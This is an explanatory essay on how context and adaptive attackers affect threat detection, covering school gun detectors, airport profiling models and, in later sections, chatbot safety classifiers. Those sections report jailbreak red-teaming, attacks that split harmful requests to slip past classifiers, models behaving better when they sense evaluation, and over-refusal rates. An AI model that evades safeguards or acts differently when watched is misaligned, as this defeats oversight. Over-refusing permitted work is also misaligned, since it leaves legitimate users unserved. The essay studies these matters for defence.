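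An attacker with some idea of what people normally carry can fit in without knowing anything about the classifier. Of the 25 attackers in the U.S. Secret Service study who used guns, 12 brought them into school in backpacks. Others used a golf bag, a gym bag or a guitar case. At least 17 hid the gun on the way to the school grounds or on the way in, while three carried it openly.

A camera that looks for visible guns would have missed these attackers' hidden guns at any threshold, at least until they took them out, so a lenient setting would have made little difference on the way in. Leniency matters more for detectors that examine bags. If instrument cases set off a detector every morning, staff have good reason to start waving the cases through. That would relax the rule for a container that attackers have used at least twice.

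### How context can expose tampering

Context can also make an attacker's work harder, because anyone who fakes one detail has to make it consistent with the rest of the context. In the Norwegian study, a thief with the right password and country could still give themselves away by using the wrong device.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Connecting the Dots*, applied this idea to pictures altered to deceive an object detector. Small changes to a stop sign can make a detector label it a speed limit sign. But the sign still stands beside a pedestrian crossing and a street nameplate, where a speed limit sign would be unusual. The researchers trained a network to describe each part of a picture and its relation to the other objects, the background and the whole scene. For each type of object, a second network learned to reproduce the descriptions that normally go with that type. If it reproduces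 one badly, the label doesn't match the object or its surroundings, and the system reports possible tampering.

The check detected attacks that changed an object's label, hid an object or made a false one appear. In most tests, the area under the curve was above 0.95, over 20 percent better than a leading method that ignored context. This area is the chance that the check gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen altered region than to a randomly chosen unaltered one, so guessing would score 0.5. But if the suspicion scores followed bell curves of equal width, like the gun detector's scores in the corridor example, an area of 0.95 would mean catching only about half of the altered regions at a false alarm rate of 1 percent.

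The attackers in these tests knew the object detector well but did not try to get past the check. Yin, Li and colleagues later found in *ADC* (2021) that attackers who account for such a check usually get past it.

For a school, it matters more whether context makes the system less or more suspicious of a possible gun. A context prior treats a gun in a classroom as unlikely, so it demands stronger evidence before flagging one. A consistency check treats the same gun as out of place and examines it more closely. Someone who attacks at random would benefit from the prior and be hindered by the check. An attacker who wants the detector to mistake a rifle for a clarinet, though, would find the check easiest to pass outside the band room, where a clarinet belongs, so the check is weakest where the school most needs protection from this kind of attack.

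### Which attackers could do this

Online fraudsters have the best opportunities to learn a rule, because a failed login doesn't get them arrested and they can try another account a second later. An organized terrorist group has far fewer attempts but can spread them over several people. Chakrabarti and Strauss accept that a profile might flag most of a group's members. The group still succeeds if it finds one member whom the profile doesn't flag, an option that a lone attacker doesn't have.

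School attackers mostly act alone. None of the 41 in the U.S. Secret Service study appeared to have direct help in planning the attack. Four thought about recruiting others or tried to, and one of them decided against it because asking might have exposed the plan. An armed student who sets off a detector is unlikely to get a second chance, so school attackers mostly can't use methods that depend on repeated testing.

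The attackers also had little time. Eight of the 25 who used guns got the weapon on the day of the attack, and another five the day before. In 21 of the 41 cases, other people could have observed some planning beyond a statement of intent. This planning usually began less than six months before the attack, and in ten cases less than one month. Nine attackers used deception to avoid detection, such as lying about materials they had bought, and only five researched their target.

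These figures include only planning that others could observe, so the true share of planners may be higher. The study covers only attackers who selected a target beforehand, so it excludes impulsive violence by design. A student who pulls out a gun in the middle of an argument hasn't planned around a lenient threshold in the band corridor, so the threshold would matter only by chance, as the base rate assumes.

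The figures also don't measure how many students would use a lenient rule if a school had one. The attacks took place before gun-detecting cameras were common in schools, and a student who knows that the detector ignores long dark objects near the band room needs no further research. Almost any student who thinks about the attack for a day could choose a time or place and fit in with what is normal there, but most could not forge the school's own records.

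Which attackers plan may also matter more than how many do. According to the U.S. Secret Service, attackers who carried out mass attacks showed more than twice as many planning behaviors on average as those who harmed fewer people. If careful planners are the ones who exploit a context rule, the misses it adds will be more harmful than average, and a calculation that weights every missed gun equally will underestimate that harm.

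## Whether context still pays when adversaries respond

The debate over whether screeners should use context that attackers can learn has mostly been about airports. In *The Trouble with Airport Profiling*, Schneier (2012) argues that terrorists will try to avoid any profile that screeners adopt. He cites the 2004 bombing of two Russian planes by Chechen women, whom the planners chose because Russian security checked women less thoroughly. He thinks random extra checks work better, because they leave attackers too unsure of success to try. Chakrabarti and Strauss reached a similar conclusion from their model of the CAPS profile.

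The opposing view is that a screener who anticipates the response can't lose by having more information, because ignoring it remains an option. A uniform rule is just a context rule whose thresholds happen to be equal. Suppose the screener works out how attackers would respond to every possible rule, adds up the costs and picks the cheapest. Allowing context adds rules to the list, and a longer list can't have a more expensive cheapest item:

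lowest cost over all context rules ≤ lowest cost over all uniform rules

The proof is valid, but it assumes a lot. The screener has to predict the attackers' response correctly, be free to choose any rule on the list, and stick to its choice after attackers have seen it.

### Why the airport models disagree

Cavusoglu, Kwark and colleagues (2013), in *Passenger Profiling and Screening for Aviation Security in the Presence of Strategic Attackers*, support the second view. They assume that attackers can game the profile by changing their attributes and behavior, and they compare three setups:

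- Without profiling, every passenger goes through a screening device, and staff search those who set it off.
- In the first profiling setup, staff search everyone the profile classifies as an attacker. The other passengers go through the device as before.
- In the second, everyone goes through a device, but its settings differ between passengers classified as attackers and the rest.

Both profiling setups, used optimally, did at least as well as no profiling on total security cost, the share of normal passengers searched, and the share of attackers caught. This held even when attackers could game the profile, though the benefit was larger when gaming was harder. Neither setup beat the other on every measure.

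The 2002 model by Chakrabarti and Strauss does not contradict the 2013 result, which is about the best way to use a profile, because the model keeps the profile fixed regardless of what attackers have learned. An airport that could change its rule could move all its extra checks to random selection and do exactly as well as the airport without a profile.

By the 2002 figures, the airport should switch to random selection once about 88 percent of attackers have found a way around the profile, assuming the profile flags half of the attackers who know nothing about it. An airport would struggle to estimate that share, since the profile catches the attackers who get around it least often.

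A profile's value also depends on how the screener uses it. *An Analysis of the Impact of Passenger Profiling for Transportation Security* (Cavusoglu, Koh and Raghunathan, 2010) studied the U.S. government's arrangement for CAPS, in which staff searched everyone the profile flagged and sent everyone else through a screening device. If the device was good enough, adding the profile could raise costs, catch fewer attackers, make alarms less reliable and inconvenience more normal passengers. Using two devices, one set for flagged passengers and the other for everyone else, avoided most of these problems. One likely reason is that the CAPS arrangement searches flagged passengers based on the profile alone, whereas the two-device arrangement combines the profile with the device's evidence.

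### When probing puts attackers off

What attackers learn by testing a profile may discourage them. *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?* (Martonosi and Barnett, 2006) describes a lone terrorist who will attack only with at least a 25 percent chance of success. Ordinary screening would stop the terrorist 20 percent of the time, and a thorough search would do so 85 percent of the time. The profile has a 60 percent chance of selecting the terrorist for a thorough search, and there are no random searches.

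A terrorist who doesn't test the system has a 41 percent chance of success (0.6 × 15 percent plus 0.4 × 80 percent) and so attacks. A trial flight shows the terrorist which search to expect. If it is the thorough one, the chance of success is only 15 percent, so the terrorist gives up. Otherwise, the terrorist attacks and succeeds 80 percent of the time. The trial flight therefore makes passengers safer, because it lowers the overall chance of a successful attack to 32 percent (0.4 × 80 percent).

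The result depends on how much risk the terrorist will accept. The same calculation for other values gives:

| Lowest chance of success the terrorist accepts | Successful attacks without a trial flight | Successful attacks after a trial flight |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 41% | 41% |
| 15 to 41% | 41% | 32% |
| 41 to 80% | 0% | 32% |
| Over 80% | 0% | 0% |

In the third row, the trial flight encourages a terrorist who would otherwise have stayed at home. In another example, Martonosi and Barnett assume that the lowest acceptable chance is equally likely to be anywhere between 25 and 75 percent. Under the same assumption here, the average chance of a successful attack is 13 percent without a trial flight and 32 percent with one. They claim only that probing can sometimes prevent an attack. That is true, but on these numbers probing more often helps the attacker.

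Their stronger argument is for better screening of everyone. If C is the chance that the profile flags a terrorist, p₁ is the catch rate of ordinary screening and p₂ is that of the thorough search, then with few random searches:

chance of stopping an attack ≈ p₁ + C × (p₂ − p₁)

They guess that the profile flags 50 percent of terrorists (C), that ordinary screening stops 20 percent of those it misses (p₁), and that a thorough search stops 50 percent of those it flags (p₂), so security stops 35 percent of attacks. Improving ordinary screening by five points would raise this to 40 percent, provided the thorough search improves as much, which is plausible because it includes ordinary screening. To achieve the same through the profile alone, it would have to flag 67 percent of terrorists. Security selected nine of the 19 September 11 hijackers, or 47 percent, but CAPS flagged only six, so the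 profile's own success rate was 32 percent. The other three were selected because of problems with their travel documents.

Improving screening by five points for every passenger helps more when deterrence is included. With the same spread of acceptable risks, the chance that a terrorist attacks and succeeds drops from 52 to 42 percent, because some terrorists no longer think the attack is worth trying. The model doesn't include the cost of each improvement, and the better screening may be far more expensive than a better profile.

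*Passenger Profiling, Imperfect Screening, and Airport Security* (Persico and Todd, 2005) shows in a model that better targeting reduces crime in the targeted group but not necessarily overall, whereas better detection always reduces overall crime. If a school installs sharper cameras in every corridor, for example, attackers can't avoid them by taking a different route.

### The square-root rule

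Press (2009), in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, asks how often checkpoints should select each person when one person in a large population is dangerous. The checkpoints keep no record of whom they have cleared, so they may check the same innocent person many times. Let p be the probability that a particular person is the dangerous one, and q the probability that any given check selects that person. If that person is the dangerous one, finding them takes 1/q checks on average. Averaging over everyone it might be gives:

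expected number of checks = sum of p/q over all people

The values of q must add up to one, so checking one person more often means checking somebody else less often. At the minimum, shifting a little probability from one person to another must leave the sum of p/q unchanged. A small increase in q reduces p/q at a rate of p/q², so p/q² must be the same for everyone, and q is therefore proportional to the square root of p. A person who is 100 times as likely to be dangerous should be checked 10 times as often. *To Catch Terrorists, Think Quantum Mechanically?* gives the same derivation using a Lagrange multiplier.

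Checking people in direct proportion to p, their estimated probability of being dangerous, is no better on average than checking at random. In a group of 10,000 where 100 people are each 100 times as likely to be dangerous as any of the others, both methods take an average of 10,000 checks to find the dangerous person. Proportional checking does no better because it repeatedly rechecks innocent people in the suspicious group. The square-root rule, which checks people in proportion to the square root of p, takes about 5,970.

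Meng (2012), in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, objects that this is the wrong goal for an airport. A terrorist who gets onto a plane with a bomb won't pass through another checkpoint, so the airport should minimize the chance of missing the terrorist the first time. If the probabilities are right, it does that best by checking the people with the highest ones. In Meng's example, one of 880 passengers is a terrorist, and the airport can search 220 passengers. There is a 40 percent chance that the terrorist is among the 40 most suspicious passengers, a 50 percent chance that the terrorist is in a middle group of 200, and a 10 percent chance that the terrorist is among the remaining 640.

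Neither model has a strategic adversary, though Meng mentions gaming as a complication. If the terrorist can pass for a member of any group and knows the rule, the ranking of the three rules reverses:

| Whom the airport searches | Terrorist escapes, fixed probabilities | Terrorist escapes, free choice of group |
|---|---|---|
| 220 passengers at random | 75% | 75% |
| By the square-root rule | 34% | 88% |
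| The 220 most suspicious | 15% | 100% |

The first column of results comes from Meng. The second follows from how often each rule searches the least suspicious group, which is a quarter of the time, an eighth of the time or never. Rules that gain more from accurate probabilities also lose more here when the terrorist can change them.

### Rare guns and familiar clarinets

Context enters Bayes' rule through the base rate and the likelihood ratio. In a school's band corridor, the fact that guns are rare belongs in the base rate, which attackers can change by bringing guns there. The fact that long dark objects there are usually clarinets belongs in the likelihood ratio because it describes the harmless objects, and an attacker who brings a gun doesn't change what the musicians carry.

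Suppose attackers know the rule, can reach every corridor equally easily and value them all equally. They will all go where the detection rate is lowest. A higher rate in any other corridor then catches nobody and only causes false alarms, so the school can lower it to match the lowest rate without missing any more attackers. The best rule therefore has the same detection rate in every corridor. Context can still help the school achieve that rate with fewer false alarms.

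In the invented example of the two corridors, the detector's scores had the same bell curves in both places, so catching the same share of guns in each requires the same threshold. Knowing that guns are rare outside the band room then doesn't help. But suppose the school trains the detector on its own clarinets, music stands and instrument cases, much as the wildlife detector learned the rocks and bushes in front of its camera. If this widens the separation between the scores for guns and harmless objects from 3 to 4 in the band corridor, a threshold of 2.5 there still catches 93.3 percent of guns, and the false alarm rate falls from 6.7 to 0.6 percent.

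The table compares this with the two earlier rules for the band corridor. It totals the errors under each rule, counting a missed gun as 10,000 false alarms.

| Guns in the band corridor | Uniform threshold (1.5) | Lenient threshold (3.04) | Knowledge of local objects (2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67,500 | 6,300 | 6,900 |
| 15 | 76,800 | 78,300 | 16,200 |
| 100 | 133,600 | 515,200 | 73,000 |

The lenient threshold does slightly better with one gun, but knowledge of local objects does better with two, and its advantage grows with each additional attacker. A real detector might gain much less than a full point of separation from that knowledge, so a school would have to measure the gain.

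The average detection rate can also hide poor detection of one type of weapon. A detector that learns only that long dark objects are normal near the band room may flag rifles less often and pistols more often. The overall rate could stay at 93 percent while the detector missed most rifles, and an attacker would choose a rifle. Detection rates therefore have to be equal across types of weapon as well as across places.

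Disguise can undo the gain. If an attacker makes a gun look enough like a clarinet to lower its average score from 4 to 3, the threshold of 2.5 catches only 69 percent of guns disguised this way. Lowering the threshold to 1.5 would restore the detection rate to 93.3 percent, but it would also return the false alarm rate to 6.7 percent. A disguise that took a point off the original detector's score would also reduce its detection rate to 69 percent, so the local version is more vulnerable only if its scores are easier to lower. They may well be, because everyone at the school knows which harmless objects it treats as likely.

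Jung, Kannan and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior*, arrive at much the same distinction from a model of deterrence. A court tries to minimize crime by choosing whom to punish on the basis of an imperfect score. People commit a crime if it is worth more to them than staying honest, and groups differ in how tempting crime is. What deters people is how much committing the crime raises their chance of punishment:

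deterrent = detection rate − false alarm rate

False alarms weaken deterrence because someone who may be punished anyway has less to lose by committing a crime. Deterrence is greatest when the court punishes everyone whose score is more likely for a guilty person than for an innocent one (a likelihood ratio above 1). If the score works equally well for every group, this rule sets the same threshold for all of them, even if their crime rates differ. A group's crime rate helps predict guilt, but an individual can't change it by staying honest, so using it distorts the incentive.

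For the invented gun detector, a likelihood ratio of 1 corresponds to a score of 1.5. Setting the threshold there gives a deterrent of about 87 percentage points, compared with 48 at the lenient threshold of 3.04. Jung and colleagues find that the best thresholds and error rates can differ between groups when the evidence is better for one than another. If the separation in the band corridor were 4, the best threshold would be 2 and the deterrent would be 95 points. The rule therefore still depends on context about the evidence, but not on context about the crime rate.

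A school shouldn't adopt this threshold directly. The court in the model cares about false alarms only because they weaken deterrence, while a school also has to consider the students its police might handcuff. Also, offenders in the model can choose whether to commit a crime but not where.

### When only some attackers move

Few schools would face attackers who all move freely, since many are after a particular person and others act on impulse. Suppose some of the 100 hallway attackers will go wherever detection is lower and the others will stay. With the original detector, whose separation is 3 in both corridors, the total costs are:

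| Attackers free to move | Original context rule | Best uniform rule | Best rule that anticipates the move | Its detection rate, hallway / band corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140,000 | 187,000 | 140,000 | 93% / 49% |
| 10 | 185,000 | 187,000 | 164,000 | 93% / 78% |
| 30 | 274,000 | 187,000 | 182,000 | 92% / 87% |
| 50 | 364,000 | 187,000 | 187,000 | 90% / 90% |

The optimistic argument holds in every row, since the rule that accounts for attackers moving never does worse than the best uniform rule. But most of the saving disappears quickly as more attackers can move. With 10 able to move, the school keeps about half of the original saving, and with 30 it keeps a tenth. Once half of the attackers can move, the best rule treats both corridors alike.

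An attacker may also lose something by moving. *Profiling, Screening and Criminal Recruitment* (Cotton and Li, 2013) models a smuggling or terrorist organization that recruits a courier from one of two groups while a border officer decides how often to search each group. If the groups are the same size, the officer can search 30 percent of people, and recruiting from the first group costs more by 10 percent of the value of a successful crossing, then in equilibrium the officer searches 25 percent of the first group and 35 percent of the second. The ten-point gap exactly cancels the difference in recruiting costs, so the organization has no reason to prefer either group and keeps its choice unpredictable.

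The officer catches 30 percent of couriers this way, the same share as under a complete ban on profiling, so free use of the profile gains nothing in this model. A rule that limits the gap to nine points catches more, because the organization then always recruits from the cheaper group, and the officer searches 34.5 percent of that group. The limit works by committing the officer in advance. Without it, an officer who knew that every courier came from that group would search it more heavily, and the organization would stop using it. Even if more information can't hurt, it may therefore do little for a screener who can't commit.

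The same reasoning shows how much detection rates can safely differ between the corridors. Under the original context rule, going past the band room raises an attacker's chance of escaping detection by 45 percentage points. An attacker would stay in the hallway only if the detour's drawbacks outweighed 45 percent of the value of success. If the difference were five points, a much smaller deterrent would be enough, such as a locked door or a long walk past the main office.

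Some targets also matter more than others. Laszka, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos (2015), in *Optimal Personalized Filtering Against Spear-Phishing Attacks*, study email filters in an organization whose attackers pick particular employees to deceive. They use a security game, in which the defender commits to a rule and the attacker responds after seeing it. The attacker picks the employees for whom the filter's miss rate multiplied by the possible damage is highest. The defender's best response is to make this product equal for many of the employees:

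miss rate × damage = the same value for each of these employees

If deceiving the head of finance would do five times as much damage as deceiving an assistant, the filter should miss malicious emails to the head of finance at a fifth of the rate. Detection rates should be equal only if every target is worth the same. The model also includes malicious email that isn't aimed at anyone in particular, like the attackers who stay in the hallway. Because of these emails and the harm from blocking legitimate ones, damage multiplied by miss rate isn't the same for every employee. A few employees may be so valuable that attackers will target them anyway, and others are never worth targeting.

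Laszka and colleagues tested personalized thresholds on 31 simulated employees, using filters trained on two public email collections. These thresholds led to lower losses than either of two uniform ones for every number of targets tested. The result is encouraging for context rules designed around an attacker's choices, but the researchers invented the damage figures and assumed that attackers would respond as the model predicts. The test therefore measures how much a defender gains when that prediction is right.

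### Where the optimistic argument fails

Operators usually set thresholds from past data, which only describe how attackers behaved under the old rule. In the worst case, all 100 hallway attackers can move, and each year the school relaxes the threshold in whichever corridor had fewer guns the year before. The attackers switch to the lenient corridor each year, and the annual cost is about 587,000, more than three times that of the best uniform rule. The school would make this mistake even if it knew last year's base rates exactly.

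A patient attacker can also corrupt the data on purpose. *Countering Attacker Data Manipulation in Security Games* (Butler, Nguyen and Sinha, 2021) considers defenders who predict an attacker's behavior from records of earlier attacks. An attacker who knows this can behave differently while the defender is learning, so that the defender protects the wrong targets later. The paper develops a way to estimate the attacker's true behavior despite the deception. A school has so few attacks to learn from that even unmanipulated data would support only a rough estimate.

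Motives are just as hard to estimate. Martonosi and Barnett think the hardest number to know in their model is how much risk a terrorist will accept, and a school would also have to guess how many attackers can move. Guessing too low costs more than guessing too high. If the school plans for 10 mobile attackers and there are 30, its rule costs 194,000, compared with 187,000 for the best uniform rule. If it plans for 30 and there are 10, its rule costs 172,000, still well below the uniform rule. A school that isn't sure should therefore assume that more attackers can move than it seems.

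Finally, the screener may not be able to ignore the context. The U.S. government could in principle have switched off the CAPS profile, but an operator can't simply switch off context that a detector has learned. If that context lowers the detector's scores for guns in classrooms, using the same threshold everywhere leaves classrooms less protected. The optimistic argument falls back on a uniform rule, but that rule would need equal detection rates everywhere. To achieve them, the operator would have to measure the detector's misses in each place and then adjust or retrain it.

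## Context in classifiers for chatbots and online accounts

A company that runs a chatbot gets much of its context from the users it is screening, who may have a reason to lie. It still can't ignore context, because it often can't tell from the wording alone whether a request is dangerous. For example, a hospital pharmacist and a poisoner can ask the same question about a lethal dose.

The table lists the main kinds of context, roughly in order of how cheaply a user can invent them.

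| Context | What a user must do to invent it |
|---|---|
| Claimed profession or purpose | Type a sentence |
| Time of use | Wait for the right hour |
| Earlier conversation | Write several plausible messages |
| Operator's stated purpose | Open a developer account and describe a product |
| Account history | Use an account normally for months, or get hold of someone else's |
| Verified identity | Misuse documents, take over a verified account or recruit its owner |

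The operator is the business that builds a product on an AI model and gives the model standing instructions. Customers of a pharmacy's chatbot can't rewrite those instructions, so the purpose stated there is fairly good evidence about the customers, but it is poor evidence about the operator, who may have made the pharmacy up. Which kind of context is harder to fake can also change. Where criminals sell stolen login profiles, as on the markets described earlier, an old account may be easier to get than a convincing conversation is to fake.

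### What a claim is worth once everyone makes it

Suppose 20 percent of harmless users who ask a sensitive question state a relevant profession, and 10 percent of harmful users do. The statement has a likelihood ratio of 10/20, so it halves the odds that the user is harmful. If those odds were 1 to 10,000, they are now 1 to 20,000, and a classifier could reasonably be a little more lenient.

Harmful users then learn that the statement works. Once all of them make it, and harmless users make it as often as before, the likelihood ratio is 100/20, so the statement multiplies the odds of harm by five, to 1:2,000. A classifier that still halved the odds would underestimate them by a factor of ten.

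Harmless users would probably also learn to state a profession, because it gets their questions answered. If 80 percent of them did, the ratio would be 1.25, and the statement would provide almost no evidence either way.

A verified credential loses its value more slowly. Suppose 2 percent of harmless users hold one, compared with 0.1 percent of harmful users, who either stole it or work in the profession. Holding the credential then cuts the odds that a user is harmful by a factor of 20. If harmful users raise their share to 0.5 percent, the credential still cuts those odds by a factor of 4. Its value disappears only when harmful users are as likely to hold one as harmless users. Not having the credential barely raises suspicion, since 98 percent of harmless users don't have it either.

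Statements that are easy to make can still be good evidence when they count against the person making them. Few people would falsely tell a chatbot that they are 14 or that they plan to hurt someone, because either is likely to get them less help. An operator can therefore act on such statements without checking them, as long as it only becomes stricter.

### How much context changes people's judgments

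*CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI models judge the safety of a request as people do when both know the situation. It pairs each of 450 problematic requests from an existing test of refusals with a safe and an unsafe context. The descriptions of these contexts follow Contextual Integrity, a theory of privacy in which whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it and on what terms.

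According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page, about 21 people judged each of the 900 combinations, and the majority view counted as the correct answer. The experiment then tested seven models on the same combinations in three ways: a direct yes or no, a score from 1 to 10, and the probability the model assigned to each possible answer.

Context had a large effect on people's judgments, and a difference that big would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. Models often disagreed with people, especially commercial models in safe contexts. These models presumably kept objecting to requests that people found acceptable once they knew the context. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) criticizes the models that developers use to grade other models' answers on similar grounds.

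CASE-Bench stipulates its contexts, so every context is true. Like the results for wildlife photographs, its results therefore show how much context helps when nobody lies about it. A model that ignores a user's unverified claim about their profession would score badly on this test, but ignoring the claim might be sensible in real use.

Lying is less of a problem where the user is the person at risk. In *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare*, Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues (2026) point out that millions of people ask chatbots for advice about money and health, where the harm depends on the user's circumstances. Someone with diabetes who asks about fasting has good reason to mention the diabetes. A model that takes such facts into account can give safer advice without helping adversaries.

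The model's own judgment is also only one part of the system. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) separates refusals written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from blocks by a separate classifier. On a set of harmless requests chosen because they sound harmful, the classifier blocked 17.4 percent and the model refused another 6.2 percent. The classifier made nearly three quarters of these mistakes, and teaching the model to understand context better would not have prevented them. Test results may also overstate how well models behave, because models tend to behave somewhat better when they infer that someone is evaluating them, as *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment* discusses.

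### Reading the whole conversation

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the separate classifiers that Anthropic developed to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. An AI model uses it to write large numbers of harmless and harmful examples, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. One classifier checks what the user writes, and another checks the answer as the model produces it and can stop it partway through.

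The main targets were universal jailbreaks, ways of phrasing requests that get past the safeguards on most questions in a field. Anthropic offered rewards of up to $15,000, and about 183 people spent an estimated 4,700 hours trying to find one. Nobody got answers to all ten test questions that were even half as detailed as an unguarded model's. But this prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which was too much for practical use.

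For a later version, which covered only chemical weapons, Sharma and colleagues set thresholds by limiting wrongful refusals, much as the Neyman–Pearson rule does. According to *Exstill* (2026), the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 19, or 0.38 percentage points. The classifiers added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model. Similar classifiers for the full range of weapons had a false alarm rate of about 1.74 percent.

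*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) examines a weakness in checking questions and answers separately. Attackers could get answers that were recognizably dangerous only when read with the question. They could also spread a harmful question across a long, ordinary-looking message. Anthropic therefore replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with everything before it in the conversation.

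The conversation clarifies what a message means, so it improves the classifier's likelihood ratio without assuming, as trusting a stated profession does, that certain users are safe. Attackers also have trouble withholding this context, because the model needs it to understand the request. But the conversation also includes whatever users claim about themselves, and the classifier must be trained not to give those claims too much weight.

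Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems by paying people to attack them. They counted a vulnerability as high-risk if it produced reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| System | Computing cost, older design = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 19 | 0.073% |
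| Exchange classifier | 150 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap exchange classifier, then a stronger one | 27.8 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5 | 5 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier halved the rate of vulnerabilities, but the counts are small. The older design had 13 in 695,000 attempts, and the new one had 2 in 226,000. If the two were equally robust, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The evidence is stronger when we include the two later systems, which also read the whole exchange. Together, the three systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance only about one time in 20. Other things also changed between tests, such as the questions and the underlying models.

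Refusals of real traffic fell by nearly half, even though Anthropic had set both designs to refuse the same share of a public collection of conversations. Context seems to have reduced both kinds of error, which changing the threshold can't do. The paper also compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 2025 rate of 0.38 percent. That comparison overstates the effect of context, because the paper's own version of the older design refused only 0.073 percent.

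To keep costs down, the final system screens every exchange with a probe like the one Google DeepMind built for Gemini. The probe sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to a stronger classifier, and the system uses a weighted combination of their scores to decide the outcome. If the older design cost about as much as the 2025 version, the final one adds less than 1 percent to the cost of running the model. An attack that the probe scores as harmless never reaches the stronger classifier, just as a school's reviewers never see a gun that raises no alarm.

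OpenAI also uses small, fast classifiers to decide which messages its slower reasoning classifier should examine, according to *Exstill*. To avoid making users wait, it sometimes runs the slower check while the chatbot answers instead of beforehand. Such a check can lead to action against an account, but it may come too late to stop the user from seeing the answer.

None of these systems is impenetrable. Experts outside the reward program found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* states that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defenses. An exchange classifier is also limited to a single conversation. If someone splits a project across several conversations, connecting the pieces requires the account's history.

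### Who bears the cost of refusals

A refusal rate of 0.05 percent is one request in 2,000, averaged over all of the chatbot's users. Most people never ask about toxins or software flaws, so the refusals are concentrated among those who do. Sharma and colleagues found that wrongful refusals increased more noticeably for chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

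*BioFirewall* (2026) measured how often Claude models refused to examine harmless and toxic biological sequences:

| Model | Refused, toxins | Refused, harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |

Opus 4.8 was 11.5 times as likely to refuse a toxin as a harmless sequence, while Sonnet 5 was only 2.2 times as likely. Even Opus 4.8 refused about one in 15 harmless sequences. These figures measure refusals by the models and don't directly measure Anthropic's separate classifiers, but they show how far a biologist's experience can be from the average. A company that wants to reduce refusals for such users without relaxing the rules for everyone needs some way to identify those users.

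### Predicting a user's age

OpenAI uses account history to decide which users should get stricter rules. *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* (Panzer, 2026) reports that the rollout of age prediction began on 20 January 2026, with the European Union to follow. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* lists some of the signals, including the account's age, when its owner is usually active, how they use it over time and their stated age.

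ChatGPT tightens its filters if the system classifies a user as probably under 18. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's New Age Radar* lists the affected material as graphic violence, depictions of self-harm, risky viral challenges, sexual or romantic role-play, and content that promotes extreme beauty standards.

OpenAI gives more weight to a stated age that brings stricter treatment than to one that brings more lenient treatment. It automatically applies the extra protections to users who say at sign-up that they are under 18, but it treats a claim to be an adult as only one signal among several.

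Adults can correct a mistaken age prediction. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a prediction can change, so someone who has used the adult version may later lose it. They keep their account and receive an email and a prompt to verify their age. Verifying that they are an adult removes the protections. The check uses a selfie and is run through a company called Persona, according to TestingCatalog's *OpenAI introduces age prediction for ChatGPT safety controls*. An adult who doesn't want to provide a selfie may have to accept the stricter rules.

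Even a fairly accurate prediction could put many adults in that position. Suppose 10 percent of accounts belong to minors, and the system flags 90 percent of those accounts and 5 percent of adults' accounts. A third of the flagged accounts would then belong to adults.

Misses are harder to count, because a teenager whom the system treats as an adult has no reason to complain. Imitating an adult's habits for months takes more effort than typing a false birth date, but a teenager can avoid that effort by borrowing a parent's account, which already shows those habits. A selfie check doesn't prevent this if the parent has already verified the account. The same behavioral signals would be much weaker evidence that someone is planning a crime, since most criminals are adults and may otherwise use a chatbot like anyone else.

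### Verified access for security work

In the spring of 2026, AppSec Santa (2026) asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, how a piece of malware stole login credentials. The malware targeted Claude Code itself, so a defender had good reason to ask. Claude Code refused and linked to the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.7 in April with classifiers that check each request for dangerous cybersecurity content before the model can respond. Claiming to be a defender would prove nothing, since anyone who wanted to copy the malware could make the same claim.

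Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes how the company now checks such claims. Since a revision in October, it has offered three levels of access:

| Level | Work it opens up | Who can apply | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Malware analysis, incident response, checking vulnerabilities | Individuals and organizations | No default limit |
| Red Team | Authorized test attacks, developing exploits | Organizations | 75 |
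| Specialized | Authorized test attacks on critical infrastructure | Organizations | 25 |

The required evidence increases with the damage a user could do. Individuals who apply for Defense Access need a government photo ID, and Anthropic may ask for a live selfie. In-house teams that apply for Red Team Access must also prove that their organization has a security program and that someone with authority over the systems approves each test, and provide evidence of the team's expertise, such as professional certificates. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the U.S. government. The email filter similarly allowed fewer misses for employees through whom an attacker could do more damage.

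Verification relaxes only some of the safeguards. At every level, Anthropic still prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and any request with stated malicious intent. The program doesn't affect the biology safeguards, so membership won't help a biologist whom the classifiers wrongly block.

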